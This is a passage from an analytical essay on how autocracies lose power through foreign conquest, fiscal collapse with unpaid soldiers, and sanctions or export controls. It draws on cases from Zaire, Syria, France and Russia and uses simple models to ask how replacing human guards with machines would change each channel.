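A simple model shows how much difference this could make. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916 that when every fighter can fire at every enemy, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. Suppose an attacker with A units fights a defender with D units of equal quality, and the defender stops fighting when a fraction f of his force is left. The attacker then has

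√(A² − D² + (fD)²)

units remaining. Let human defenders give up after losing a third of their force (f = 2/3), and let machines fight until none is left (f = 0).

| Attacker's size relative to the defender | Attacker's losses against human defenders (%) | Attacker's losses against machines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 22 | 45 |
| 1.5 times | 13 | 25 |
| 3 times | 3 | 6 |

To defeat machines that never give up, an attacker has to destroy three times as much of the defending force as he would to defeat human soldiers who give up after losing a third of their number. His own losses only about double, because a shrinking army does less and less damage. If his soldiers also give up after losing a third, they can beat any smaller human army, but they need to outnumber machines by at least 34 percent. An army that never gives up would therefore protect a ruler from an enemy of roughly his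 own strength, but do little against one three times as strong. If the attacker used machines as well, the ruler would lose even the protection against an enemy of similar strength.

The equation leaves out terrain, supplies and surprise, and real battles don't follow it closely. But refusing to surrender does not prevent conquest, as Germany's defeat in 1944 and 1945 shows. A machine army can also be easier to stop than a human one if the ruler himself gives in or the enemy gains control of its software.

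Automation might also make invasion more attractive to foreign governments. A government that can send machines has fewer of its own soldiers' deaths to justify to voters, and it could use machines to police the country it occupies. Many of America's losses in Iraq came during the insurgency, long after Baghdad fell.

### What could close the channel

Nuclear weapons are the best protection a ruler can have against invasion. No foreign army has conquered a state that had them. Qaddafi gave up his weapons programme in 2003, and NATO helped rebels overthrow him eight years later. Other rulers have noticed this. But the record is short, and nuclear states tend to be powerful or to have powerful allies, so their weapons may be only part of the reason they have not been conquered.

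Nuclear weapons do not stop every attack. Argentina seized the Falklands from a nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, presumably because its ruler, Galtieri, did not believe that Britain would use a nuclear bomb over a few islands. The threat is more credible when an enemy is approaching the capital and the ruler has little left to lose. Even then, the officers who would launch the missiles might refuse if they expected to survive under the invaders. North Korea has tried to deal with this problem through a 2022 law that requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. If machines carried out such an order, no officer could refuse, which would make the threat more credible but also make a false alarm more dangerous.

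Trying to get the weapons also risks provoking an invasion. The United States justified its invasion of Iraq largely by citing weapons of mass destruction that Saddam turned out not to have. Iran's leaders hinted in the autumn of 2026 that they might revive their nuclear programme if an American blockade continued. Reviving it might give them a lasting deterrent, or it might bring on the invasion they fear before the deterrent is ready.

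A military lead gained through AI would protect a ruler from foreign overthrow only while it was large enough to hold off every coalition willing to fight. In Lanchester's model, a defender outnumbered two to one needs units four times as effective to fight evenly, and one outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective. Rivals can copy machines or steal designs, so such a lead may not last. A ruler who overrates his lead may also start a war he cannot win, as Galtieri did without any AI. If another state has the lead, foreign overthrow becomes easier, since few governments could have flown 150 aircraft into the airspace of a hostile capital and captured the country's president.

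An alliance of autocracies would protect its members if they fought for each other. Libya sent soldiers to defend Amin, but he still fell. Iran signed a partnership treaty with Russia in January 2025, and Khamenei died in an air strike thirteen months later. Allies with troops nearby have a better record. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep a communist government in power, and France restored Gabon's president after a coup in 1964. But an ally strong enough to rescue a ruler is usually strong enough to replace him, so he would still have to fear that ally.

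A single world power would have no foreign enemies, so its ruler's mistakes could not provoke an invasion. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government would last much longer than earlier totalitarian states, partly for this reason. Conquest would become possible again if a province broke away with enough machines to defend itself and attack the centre. That would normally require somebody in control of those machines to rebel, so conquest would then depend on whether people kept cooperating with the regime.

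Unless they have nuclear weapons or govern the whole world, rulers can only make foreign conquest less likely. The risk to a particular regime depends on whether a stronger power has a reason to attack, can move forces into the country and is willing to accept the losses. Tanzania met these conditions in 1978 only because Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, gave it a reason to attack by invading its territory.

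### What the victor does with the machines

Even a successful invasion may leave an automated security system running. Hashimoto cites evidence that imposed regime change greatly increases the risk of civil war, presumably because it destroys a country's institutions and security forces. Downes found the risk greatest when the intervener replaces one leader with another, which is also the most common kind of regime change, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021). A leader chosen by foreigners often faces a backlash. A victor who remembers Iraq after 2003 would therefore have good reason to keep a system that can identify insurgents and patrol every street.

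A victor who takes over the old regime's human security forces gets officers who have friends in that regime, and some will sell information or weapons to the resistance. Machines would have no such ties. If the victor can change whose orders they accept, he could hand the system to a successor of his choice within days, and that successor would need few local supporters. Installing a puppet becomes less useful over time, partly because governments on both sides change and their interests drift apart. A victor who kept a way to switch the machines off would have leverage over the puppet that earlier victors lacked.

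Venezuela is the closest precedent for a victor keeping the old regime's security forces, though those forces are human. Washington found it easier to work with Cabello and a former intelligence chief than to dismantle the forces they led. If coercion were automated, conquest could likewise end a regime and leave the population facing the same machines. Whether people get anything better depends on the victor. The Allies disbanded the Japanese army and secret police after 1945, having come to think that their own safety required a different kind of government in Tokyo.

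## State bankruptcy and unpaid soldiers

Many soldiers of Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, had long gone without pay, and few of them fought the rebel army that took the capital in May 1997 and ended his rule. Rwandan officers led that army and several other neighbouring states helped it, so his fall also looks like a case of foreign conquest. Fiscal ruin rarely ends a regime alone, so it is hard to say how much an empty treasury contributes.

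A government that spends more than it takes in can borrow, raise taxes, print money or stop paying people. But lenders can refuse, an assembly can block new taxes, and printing money works only while shopkeepers accept the notes. If wages stop or no longer buy anything, officials stay at home and soldiers desert or loot.

### France, 1787 to 1789

France paid for its part in the American War of Independence mostly with loans. In 1786 the finance minister, Charles Alexandre de Calonne, told Louis XVI that the crown took in roughly 475 million livres a year and spent about 100 million more than that. By 1788 about half of royal spending went on the debt. Britain owed more relative to its economy but borrowed more cheaply, partly because its Parliament voted the taxes that paid the interest.

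Calonne wanted a land tax that nobles would pay too. In February 1787 he put it to a hand-picked assembly of notables, whose approval was meant to reassure lenders. The notables refused, and Louis dismissed him. The Paris parlement, a high court that registered new laws, then insisted that only the Estates-General, which had not met since 1614, could agree to new taxes. In May 1788 the crown sent soldiers to arrest two of the court's members and took away the courts' power to block laws. The soldiers obeyed, but their obedience did not make people lend. In August Louis called the Estates-General to meet the following May, and eight days later the treasury suspended part of its payments.

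In June 1789 the commoners' deputies declared themselves a National Assembly. They ruled the existing taxes illegal but authorized people to keep paying them while the Assembly sat. If Louis XVI dissolved it, every taxpayer would have a reason to stop paying.

Soldiers turned against the king late in the crisis. In July, men of the French Guards, a regiment stationed in Paris, helped a crowd take the Bastille. They lived among Parisians and resented their officers' discipline, and unpaid wages had little to do with their revolt. The king had already lost control of his revenue while most of his troops still obeyed him. Machines might have helped him collect taxes by force, but he could not have used them to get a loan.

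### Zaire, 1991 to 1997

No assembly had a comparable hold over Mobutu when his money ran out. In April 1990, under pressure from donors, he promised multi-party politics, and the government then spent heavily on the civil service and the army to calm unrest. That September part of a large copper mine caved in, and by November foreign governments had stopped much of their aid. *Fiscal Dominance and Inflation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (Nachega 2005) puts the government's deficit at 11 percent of GDP in 1990 and 23 percent in 1992. Nobody would lend to the government and it had used up its foreign reserves, so it printed money.

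Printing raises less than one might expect. The government's yearly income from it, as a share of GDP, is

s = m · g / (1 + g),

where g is the growth of the money supply during the year and m is the money people hold at the end of the year, also as a share of GDP. The fraction g / (1 + g) can never exceed 1. Once nearly all the money in circulation is new, printing faster brings in almost nothing extra, and the income depends on how much of the currency people are still willing to hold.

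According to Nachega's data, Zaire's money supply grew by about 2,480 percent in 1993 and people held money worth 24.6 percent of GDP, so printing brought the government 23.7 percent of GDP. In 1994 the money supply grew more than twice as fast, but people had got rid of their zaires as quickly as they could and held only 5.4 percent of GDP, so printing brought in 5.3 percent.

Inflation also reduced tax revenue, because taxes lose value between their due date and the day they are paid. *Zaïre's Hyperinflation, 1990-96* (Beaugrand 1997) includes this effect in a model of the crisis. Zaire also bought its banknotes from a company that wanted payment in dollars or another currency that foreigners accept. Thayer Watkins, an economist at San José State University, notes that the government eventually could not pay the company, which limited how much money it could print.

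The first big mutiny began on 23 September 1991 over a missed pay rise, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Zaire Looting Is Linked to Frustration Over Economy, Reforms*. The 31st Airborne Brigade led the looting of Kinshasa, Zaire's capital. The brigade had been one of the army's few effective units while French advisers made sure its men got food and wages, but its pay had stopped by the time of the mutiny. Civilians joined the looting, and at least 200 people died.

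In January 1993 Mobutu paid his soldiers in a new five-million-zaire note, supposedly worth about two dollars (Time's *Tender into Tinder*). His rival Étienne Tshisekedi, the prime minister, told shopkeepers to refuse the note, and when most did, the soldiers rioted. Human Rights Watch gives estimates of 300 to more than 1,000 dead, many of them ordinary soldiers killed by Mobutu's guard, the Special Presidential Division. The Independent described the guard and other loyal units racing through Kinshasa in armoured vehicles and using heavy weapons and grenades against the mutineers.

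Neither mutiny was an attempt to take power. A month after the second riot, soldiers held some 400 legislators hostage for three days, demanding that parliament make merchants accept the notes. They were attacking Mobutu's opponents over a problem that Mobutu had caused. Human Rights Watch concluded that he could keep power as long as he controlled the elite troops and the treasury. Even a bankrupt treasury could pay a few thousand guards. In *Looting, Congo style*, Guy (2021), a reporter who was in Kinshasa, recalls that Mobutu kept his protection unit fed and let the rest of the army loot, in effect as a substitute for wages.

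### Did the unpaid soldiers bring Mobutu down?

Mobutu stayed in power for more than five and a half years after the first riot, and fell only after Rwanda invaded in 1996. Hutu militants who had carried out the Rwandan genocide of 1994 were raiding Rwanda from refugee camps in eastern Zaire, and Rwanda's leaders had warned that they would act if nobody else did. Thom (1999), in *Congo-Zaire's 1996-97 Civil War*, estimates that Zaire normally had no more than a few thousand troops in the two provinces concerned, against 40,000 or more militants. Even a well-meaning government could hardly have disarmed the militants with that army. The state's weakness therefore helped give Rwanda its reason to invade, and also made the invasion easier.

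The war lasted about seven months. McNulty's *The Collapse of Zaïre* (1999) finds that the unpaid army collapsed quickly and that nearly all the organized resistance came from mercenaries, exiled Rwandan forces and, near the end, an Angolan rebel movement. The attackers took half the country with only light mortars and small arms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Army 'Defending' Zaire's Capital More Ready to Run Than Fight*. When they reached Kinshasa, thousands of unpaid soldiers readily handed in their weapons, the Minnesota Daily reported.

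In Zaire, unpaid soldiers left the regime undefended but did not bring it down. In Ethiopia in 1974, no loyal force stopped the mutiny over pay, and its leaders deposed the emperor. The danger from an unpaid army seems to depend on whether the ruler can still pay someone to crush a mutiny before it gains political leaders.

Niger's junta survived a mutiny in the capital in August 2026, when its presidential guard and other loyal units, with Russian help, put it down in about a day. Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta, how Russian forces intervened* (2026) attributes the mutiny mainly to anger over jihadist attacks. Judging by allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Exposes Cracks in the Military* (2026), low pay was one of the soldiers' hardships but played a smaller part.

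### Syria, 2024

President Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria still paid its soldiers, but the money had become almost worthless. The Syrian pound fell from 50 to the dollar in 2011 to 15,000 in 2023, which left military pay at barely $20 a month, according to New Lines Magazine's *How a Spyware App Compromised Assad's Army*. The government roughly doubled wages in 2021, but it would have had to raise them 300-fold between 2011 and 2023 to keep up with the dollar.

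Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* draws on interviews with deserters, officers and allied militia commanders, and on documents found in an abandoned intelligence office. One conscript, Farhan al-Khouli, earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on extra food, because others had stolen the rations before they arrived. His outpost near Idlib had three men instead of nine. Elsewhere, officers took bribes to excuse soldiers from duty, or sent them home and kept their salaries. On 27 November 2024, Khouli's commander phoned to say a rebel convoy was coming and the unit should fight. Khouli changed into civilian clothes, walked away, and saw others following him.

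Aleppo, Syria's second city, fell two days later, and the rebels entered Damascus on 8 December. The government announced a 50 percent pay rise during the collapse. Muhsen AlMustafa, who studies the Syrian military, thought the rise was little more than psychological support for an army that Assad no longer had time to rebuild (Enab Baladi's *11 days end 53 years*).

Bad pay cannot be the whole explanation, because the regime had survived worse desertion. By one estimate, up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted by July 2014 (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah were then sending men to fill the gaps, and Russia later sent its air force. By 2024 foreigners also ran much of the army's command. Most of Hezbollah's forces left in October for the war with Israel. Many of Iran's advisers had left that spring, and the rest left during the collapse. Officers told Reuters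 that the army's own command centre no longer worked well without them.

Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, written while the rebels were still advancing, compares the 2024 rout with eight days in early 2020 when Turkish artillery and aircraft killed more than 400 Syrian soldiers. Russia gave little air support during those days, yet the lines largely held. The article attributes the later collapse to the loss of foreign backing, corruption, desertion, and reforms that moved senior officers to the rear and discharged nearly 25,000 reservists. Too much changed between 2020 and 2024 for the comparison to isolate the effect of pay.

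In *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, Yezid Sayigh (2024) thinks shrinking and embezzled pay helps explain why the Syrian army collapsed, but not why commanders who still had loyal units chose not to defend Damascus. He suggests that a sense that Assad could no longer obtain foreign money or military support may have finally swayed them. Kabalan (2026) goes further and argues that outside events usually decide civil wars in countries like Syria. He lists five that exhausted the regime, including the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, American sanctions and a banking crisis in Lebanon.

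Assad also failed to do for his soldiers what Mobutu had done for his guard. The army drew heavily on the Alawite minority, and Sayigh argues that the president broke an implicit bargain with Alawites by letting their living standards collapse. Meanwhile, the Moshe Dayan Center's *Between Energy and Education* describes how businessmen acting as fronts channelled revenue directly to the presidency. An extra $100 a month for each of the 130,000 people the army had in 2020 would have cost $156 million a year. If the presidency could have afforded this, keeping the soldiers poor was a blunder.

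### The bill for guards and the bill for machines

As an illustration, suppose a state can use either 200,000 guards who each earn $6,000 a year or 50,000 machines that cost $40,000 each. The guards' wages come to $1.2 billion a year, which the state can pay in money it prints. The machines cost $2 billion to buy and, if they last five years, $400 million a year to replace, before power and repair. They are cheaper overall as long as power, repair and operators cost less than $16,000 a year per machine.

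But the regime may owe much of the cost of its machines abroad, in dollars. Suppose it imports all its machines, one unit of its currency initially buys one dollar, and it does not raise wages when the currency falls.

| Value of one unit of local currency | Wage bill (billions, local) | A guard's yearly pay in dollars | Machine bill (billions, local) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.2 | 6,000 | 0.4 |
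| 33 cents | 1.2 | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| 10 cents | 1.2 | 600 | 4.0 |

Once the currency has lost two-thirds of its value, the machines cost as much in local money as the guards. Inflation lets a ruler cut his guards' real pay without announcing it, though at $600 a year they would earn about what Khouli did. He can't use inflation to reduce what he pays a foreign manufacturer. However much local money he prints, he has to find $400 million a year in export earnings, reserves or foreign loans.

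A machine force would also fail more slowly than a human one. Guards who miss several months' pay may leave together, as Khouli's neighbours did, but a machine keeps working whether or not the ruler has bought its replacement. If he buys no replacements for a year, he loses about a fifth of the fleet. Machines would therefore get him through a short crisis that might ruin a human force, but in a long crisis the fleet would shrink and he could not refill it with conscripts on $40 a month.

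Machines don't loot either. Looting by Zaire's mutineers badly damaged what remained of the economy, and most of the businesses still in Kinshasa left after the second riot, according to the encyclopedia article *1991 Zaire unrest*. Corruption would be harder to get rid of. Machines have no salaries for officers to steal, but officers who sold their unit's generators and fuel in Syria could as easily sell batteries, or bill for repairs that nobody had done.

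The operators of an automated force would still need wages. If there were 2,000 of them, each earning $30,000 a year, they would cost $60 million a year, and paying them in dollars would protect their wages from local inflation. The ruler would then be paying everyone who controlled his force, whereas Mobutu could afford to pay only his guard properly.

| Link | Where it happened | Machine forces, human economy | Fully automated regime |
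|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders refuse new loans | France, Zaire | Open | Closed if the regime needs no imports |
| An assembly refuses taxes | France | Narrowed if machines can collect them | Closed |
| Soldiers desert or loot | Zaire, Syria | Narrowed to operators and technicians | Closed if only the ruler can stop the machines |
| Unpaid officials stop work | Zaire | Open | Closed |
| Foreign backers or suppliers withdraw | Syria | Open, and more dangerous | Closed if the regime makes its own parts |

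If coercion were automated, unpaid soldiers could thus no longer bring down a bankrupt regime, but part of that power would pass to foreigners. A supplier who demanded cash in advance, or a patron who stopped lending, could bring down the regime more slowly than deserters brought down Assad, which took twelve days. Even then, the regime might not collapse. As in Zaire, it could last for years with a shrinking force if nobody attacked it.

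### Oil, mines and home-made machines

A ruler who exports oil or minerals earns the dollars he would need to pay for the machines, and he needs few taxpayers to earn them. If oil brought in $10 billion a year, the $400 million for new machines would take 4 percent of that. No assembly could stop the payment, and a fall in the local currency would hardly affect his ability to make it.

But such income can disappear quickly. Zaire was rich in copper but suffered when the price fell in 1975 and again when the mine caved in. Iran's oil workers cut off the Shah's revenue in a few months. A ruler whose income comes from one mine or oilfield depends on its workers, its equipment and the price of its output, and sanctions can stop his sales.

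Money would matter much less to a ruler whose domestic economy was fully automated. If state-owned machines mine the ore, generate the power and build their own replacements, he doesn't have to pay anyone for them, and payments between ministries are only bookkeeping. He could default on every foreign debt and still keep all his patrols running. He could run short of ore, electricity or parts, but creditors couldn't use a physical shortage to demand that he call an assembly. If the machines needed even one component that his factories couldn't make, he would again need hard currency to import it, though the bill might be small.

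### Financial signs to watch

- A guard's monthly pay at the street exchange rate. Official rates hide the fall, and a wage that no longer feeds a family is a warning even if it arrives on time.
- The number of men at a post compared with the number on the payroll. Syria's army looked far larger on paper than at Khouli's outpost. For machines, the equivalent is how many of them work.
- Who gets paid in dollars, food or fuel. When one unit does and the others don't, the ruler has probably decided which unit he will need.
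- How much of the local currency people hold relative to the size of the economy. A steep drop, as in Zaire in 1994, means that the printing press is losing its power to cover the deficit.
- Hard-currency reserves measured in years of machine replacements. In the worked budget, $1 billion would last two and a half years if nothing else came in and the regime spent it on nothing else.
- The terms suppliers ask for. Cash in advance, or a mine as security, suggests that those who know the regime's accounts expect it to default.
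- Large pay rises in the middle of a crisis. They show that the ruler is worried about his soldiers, and they may come too late to buy much loyalty.

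## Sanctions, blockades and export controls

Foreign governments sometimes try to cause the kind of shortages that weakened Mobutu and Assad. Sanctions restrict a country's trade, finance or aid. A blockade stops its shipments by force, usually at sea. Export controls bar a government's own firms from selling certain products, such as advanced chips, abroad.

Sanctions, blockades and export controls can threaten a ruler in three ways. They can cause hardship, which may drive the population to revolt. They can cut the ruler's revenue, which may leave him unable to reward the elite and pay his guards. They can also keep weapons, fuel or electronics from his forces, which weakens them however loyal they are.

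### Cuba and North Korea

The American campaign against Cuba in 2026 combines sanctions, a blockade and export controls. In late January President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied the island with oil. The Council on Foreign Relations reports in *Trump’s ‘Maximum Pressure’ Campaign on Cuba, Explained* that Cuba had three nationwide blackouts in March, and also blames years of underinvestment. Amiri (2026) reports in *US escalates economic campaign against Cuba and targets China-based suppliers* that by November power cuts were lasting more than 24 hours.

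Washington has also targeted the elite's income. In May it sanctioned the head of GAESA, the army's business conglomerate, and in June the state oil company. On 5 November it added the GAESA head's daughter and the brother of a former GAESA chief, according to América TeVé's *EEUU amplía sanciones contra GAESA* (2026). The November sanctions also cover two Chinese companies that Washington accuses of procuring weapons and selling surveillance equipment to the Cuban government.

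Cuba's government was still in power in early November. The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026) reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave it a 4.5 percent chance of falling in 2026. Even if it fell, the cause might not be economic, because NTV's *Küba'ya yarım asrı aşan yaptırımlarda yeni sayfa. Hedefte 4 sektör var* (2026) reports that Trump had signalled plans for military action.

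North Korea has been under much wider restrictions for longer. In 2016 and 2017 the United Nations Security Council banned most of its main exports, including coal, iron and textiles, and later capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. These bans have no end date, but enforcement has weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them, and Russia has also paid North Korea for shells and troops. North Korea also makes money from theft, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

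### What the studies found

Governments had about 600 sanctions programmes in place by 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier, according to a survey quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Trade Sanctions* (2025). Scholars disagree about how often sanctions work. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022) puts the success rate at about 30 percent, while other researchers have put it as low as 5 percent. Drezner (2024), in *Global Economic Sanctions*, concludes from recent research that economic coercion is more effective than scholars once believed, but that its side effects are far greater. These judgments mostly concern whether sanctions change policy. A ruler can change policy and stay in power, so the 30 percent figure is weak evidence of how often sanctions end regimes.

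In *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, Marinov (2005) compared leaders across many countries and years and found that economic pressure made them more likely to lose office.

Sanctions can look more destabilizing than they are if governments choose targets who are already in trouble. Suppose the rulers they sanction would have a 14 percent yearly risk of falling even without sanctions, while other rulers have a 10 percent risk. A simple comparison would then suggest that sanctions raise the risk by 40 percent, even if they had no effect. In *Hazards or Hassles*, Licht (2015) allowed for such differences, used better data on how leaders fell, and found a much smaller effect. Licht concluded that sanctions rarely destabilize their targets.

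Whether sanctions help bring down a ruler seems to depend on the type of regime. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997, using survival models that corrected for how governments choose whom to sanction. They found that sanctions made personalist dictators more likely to fall, including by coup, but had little effect on the rulers of single-party and military regimes. They argue that personalist rulers and monarchs depend more on revenue from abroad to buy support, while party and military regimes can raise taxes and spend more on rewards and repression. A later review, *Economic sanctions and political stability and violence in target countries*, finds that sanctions have no discernible effect on the stability of autocracies, except for personalist dictatorships.

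This finding does not fit easily with the research on lost wars, in which rulers whom insiders could not easily remove seemed fairly safe after a defeat. Perhaps a ruler who has purged his rivals no longer has to fear that they will punish him for losing a war, but still has to pay the people who replaced them.

*Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026) examined 309 sanctions episodes between 1990 and 2018. Hybrid regimes, which hold multiparty elections on unfair terms, were significantly more vulnerable to sanctions than full dictatorships. Suspending aid worked at least as well as economic sanctions. Wealth helped countries withstand the loss of trade but did not seem to help them withstand the loss of aid. Smugglers can profit by supplying banned goods, but few governments want to replace aid that another has suspended.

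Greater repression also tends to follow sanctions. *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (Wood 2008) rated state violence on a five-point scale, using 3,437 yearly observations of countries between 1976 and 2001. Countries under American or UN sanctions were more repressive a year later, even after Wood allowed for civil war, protest, democracy and income, and repression was worse where sanctions were harsher. Wood argues that rulers use force to stop supporters from defecting and to deter protest. He accepts that governments often sanction countries where repression is already getting worse, so sanctions may not cause all of the increase.

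### The blockade of Germany

Britain began blockading Germany in 1914 and soon treated food as contraband. Germany had imported much of its food before the war. After the potato harvest failed in 1916, many people in cities lived on turnips. The German government later attributed 763,000 civilian deaths to the blockade, but a study in 1928 put the number at 424,000. Germany's own decisions caused part of the hunger, because the army had taken men and horses from the farms.

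The blockade weakened the German army less than the Allies hoped. It cut off Chilean nitrate, which Germany had relied on for both explosives and fertilizer. But Germany's chemical industry already knew how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and it expanded production fast enough to keep the guns supplied. The army took so much of the output that farms ran short of fertilizer, which worsened the famine.

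Hunger contributed to large strikes in Germany in 1917 and 1918, but the regime survived until the army was losing the war and the mutinies of 1918 had begun. The Allies kept up the blockade until after Germany signed the peace treaty in the summer of 1919, though they allowed some food shipments from March. By then the Kaiser had been in exile for months, and hungry Germans had no way to punish him.

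### Iraq, 1990 to 2003

The UN banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Saddam invaded Kuwait. Oil had paid for most of Iraq's imports, so incomes collapsed. But the government handed out monthly food rations, which made families more dependent on it.

From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. An inquiry led by the American banker Paul Volcker reported in 2005 that Saddam's government had taken about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and illegal surcharges under this programme. The government made nearly $11 billion more by smuggling oil outside the programme. The combined sum was far less than Iraq could have earned from free trade, but enough to look after the Republican Guard.

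Denying Iraq weapons had more effect. Iraq could not replace most of the tanks and aircraft it had lost in 1991, and American inspectors concluded after the invasion that it had not rebuilt its stocks of chemical and biological weapons. Saddam's forces could still hold down a population, but they were much less able to stop the Americans in 2003. The embargo did not end the regime in more than twelve years, but it made conquest easier.

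Venezuela's economy shrank by about 75 percent between 2013 and 2021, yet Maduro stayed in power until American forces seized him, as Regime Mechanics' *Why Economic Crises Do Not Always Topple Autocrats* points out. Much of that collapse came before the heaviest sanctions.

### Which pressure would still work

| Source of pressure | What has to follow | Machine forces, human economy | Fully automated regime |
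|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | People strike or revolt | Open for strikes, otherwise narrowed to operators | Closed |
| Lost revenue | Elites or guards abandon the ruler | Narrowed to people who can control the machines | Closed |
| Denial | Forces run short of equipment | Open, and stronger if they import it | Open until the regime makes every essential part |

Hardship and lost revenue put pressure on a ruler only through people whose help he needs. If machines guarded him, he could let his old supporters grow poorer. A personalist dictator would gain the most, because he is vulnerable to sanctions through the cost of paying his clients. *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (2026) formally models a ruler who chooses how much power to delegate to the elite. Machines would let him delegate less, so sanctions on the elite, such as freezing a general's bank account, would also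 put less pressure on him.

Cutting off a regime's supplies does not require anyone to disobey the ruler. How well it works depends on how far the regime has automated coercion. A ruler whose men carry rifles needs few imports to keep shooting, which may be one reason Wood found no reliable link between UN arms embargoes and repression. Wood suggests another reason, which is that an embargo can weaken a government's opponents at least as much as the government. In Bosnia, an embargo left Muslims facing much better equipped Serb militias.

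A ruler who buys robot police from abroad needs motors, sensors, batteries and chips for as long as he wants to keep them running. Cutting off these parts would therefore give foreign governments the most leverage over a regime that has replaced its soldiers with machines it cannot yet build.

### Foreign parts in Russian weapons

Russia is the best current test because its army uses large numbers of machines and many governments have tried to cut off the supply of parts for them. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them made by American companies, in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. Russia has continued to get foreign parts. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia fired at Ukraine on one night in October 2025 contained 102,785 of them, an average of nearly 190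 each.

The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia's imports of the goods it most needed on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Many of these goods came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. By Ukrainian counts, Russia launched about 11,000 long-range drones in 2024, including decoys, and more than 50,000 in 2025.

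The controls did raise Russia's costs. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers. But many parts are cheap, so even an increase that large adds too little to the price of a weapon to make a general stop the war. If a drone costs $50,000 and contains 190 foreign parts that used to cost $20 each, an 87 percent increase adds about $3,300, or 7 percent of the drone's price.

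A single component that a ruler cannot get at all can stop a production line. Cutting off supply is therefore most promising for parts that only a few factories make and that nothing else can replace. But most of the chips in Russian weapons are ordinary commercial products that firms all over the world buy and resell.

### Advanced chips for China

Advanced AI chips look easier to control, since few companies can make them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of these chips and the equipment for making them. The most advanced equipment comes from a single Dutch company, ASML, which has never been allowed to sell it to China.

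Smugglers nevertheless brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely around 140,000, according to a 2025 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. China's own production was limited. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But Huawei had also obtained more than two million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

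Governments can also loosen their export controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than it had previously been allowed to sell there, if the United States got 25 percent of the revenue.

Export controls on advanced chips are poorly suited to disabling an automated police force. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips, but a camera or patrol robot can run on much simpler ones. The controls might delay the software that makes autonomous units possible, but they would do little about software a ruler had already copied or downloaded.

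### What makes denial fail

The most common problem with sanctions is that a supplier stays outside the coalition. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation finds that sanctioned states can usually get what they need from third parties. China is the most important supplier for robots because its firms dominate the humanoid market. It also dominates the refining of rare earths and the production of the magnets that most robot motors use. A Western coalition could keep little of this hardware from a ruler without the help of China, which could withhold a great deal of it. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and magnets, and some foreign carmakers had to halt production within weeks.

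Stockpiles, home production and smuggling can together keep a force supplied for longer than one might expect. Suppose a force uses 10,000 motors a year and has 30,000 in storage, enough for three years without new supplies. If smugglers bring in 5,000 a year, the stock lasts six years, and if local workshops make another 3,000, it lasts fifteen. Stopping half of this force's imports would therefore leave the ruler plenty of time to build a factory, though stopping 95 percent might ruin it.

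A ruler who expects sanctions after his next war can stockpile goods before he starts it, so sanctions do the most harm to a regime that did not expect them. A blunderer is more likely than a careful planner to be unprepared. Saddam Hussein, for example, invaded Kuwait without expecting the reaction it provoked.

### Civilians without leverage

Broad sanctions harm people who had no part in their ruler's decisions. In 2025 Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that sanctions imposed without the UN were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a wide margin of error. Estimates for individual countries can be unreliable. UNICEF suggested in 1999 that Iraq had suffered half a million excess deaths among young children, but later surveys found no such rise in child deaths, and researchers concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government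 had manipulated the data.

Supporters of sanctions can argue that the hardship they cause is justified if it helps people remove a worse danger. That argument fails if the people who suffer cannot affect what the ruler does, as in a fully automated regime.

The case for pressure on such a regime would then rest on denying it the means of coercion, and a ban on robot motors should hurt civilians much less than a ban on trade. It is harder to spare civilians when hospitals and police use the same goods, because a ruler short of fuel, for example, is likely to supply his patrols first. *Cuba, Trump colpisce le navi del petrolio* (Blueconomy, 2026) reports that the American measures against Cuba exempt food and medicine. But water pumps and operating theatres need electricity, and *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026), from the little-known outlet YAC News, reports that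 3.5 million people face water shortages and more than 100,000 are waiting for surgery.

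## What automated forces need to keep running after a lost war

Cutting off supplies to an automated force can bring down a ruler only if his machines wear out before he finds another source. A lost war makes that more likely, because it destroys machines and he may also lose the factories and trade routes he needs to replace them. He may also need the surviving machines within days, to control his population once it learns of the defeat.

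### What the machines use up

| Input | Where it comes from | Cruder substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Mostly one company, TSMC in Taiwan | Older chips running simpler software |
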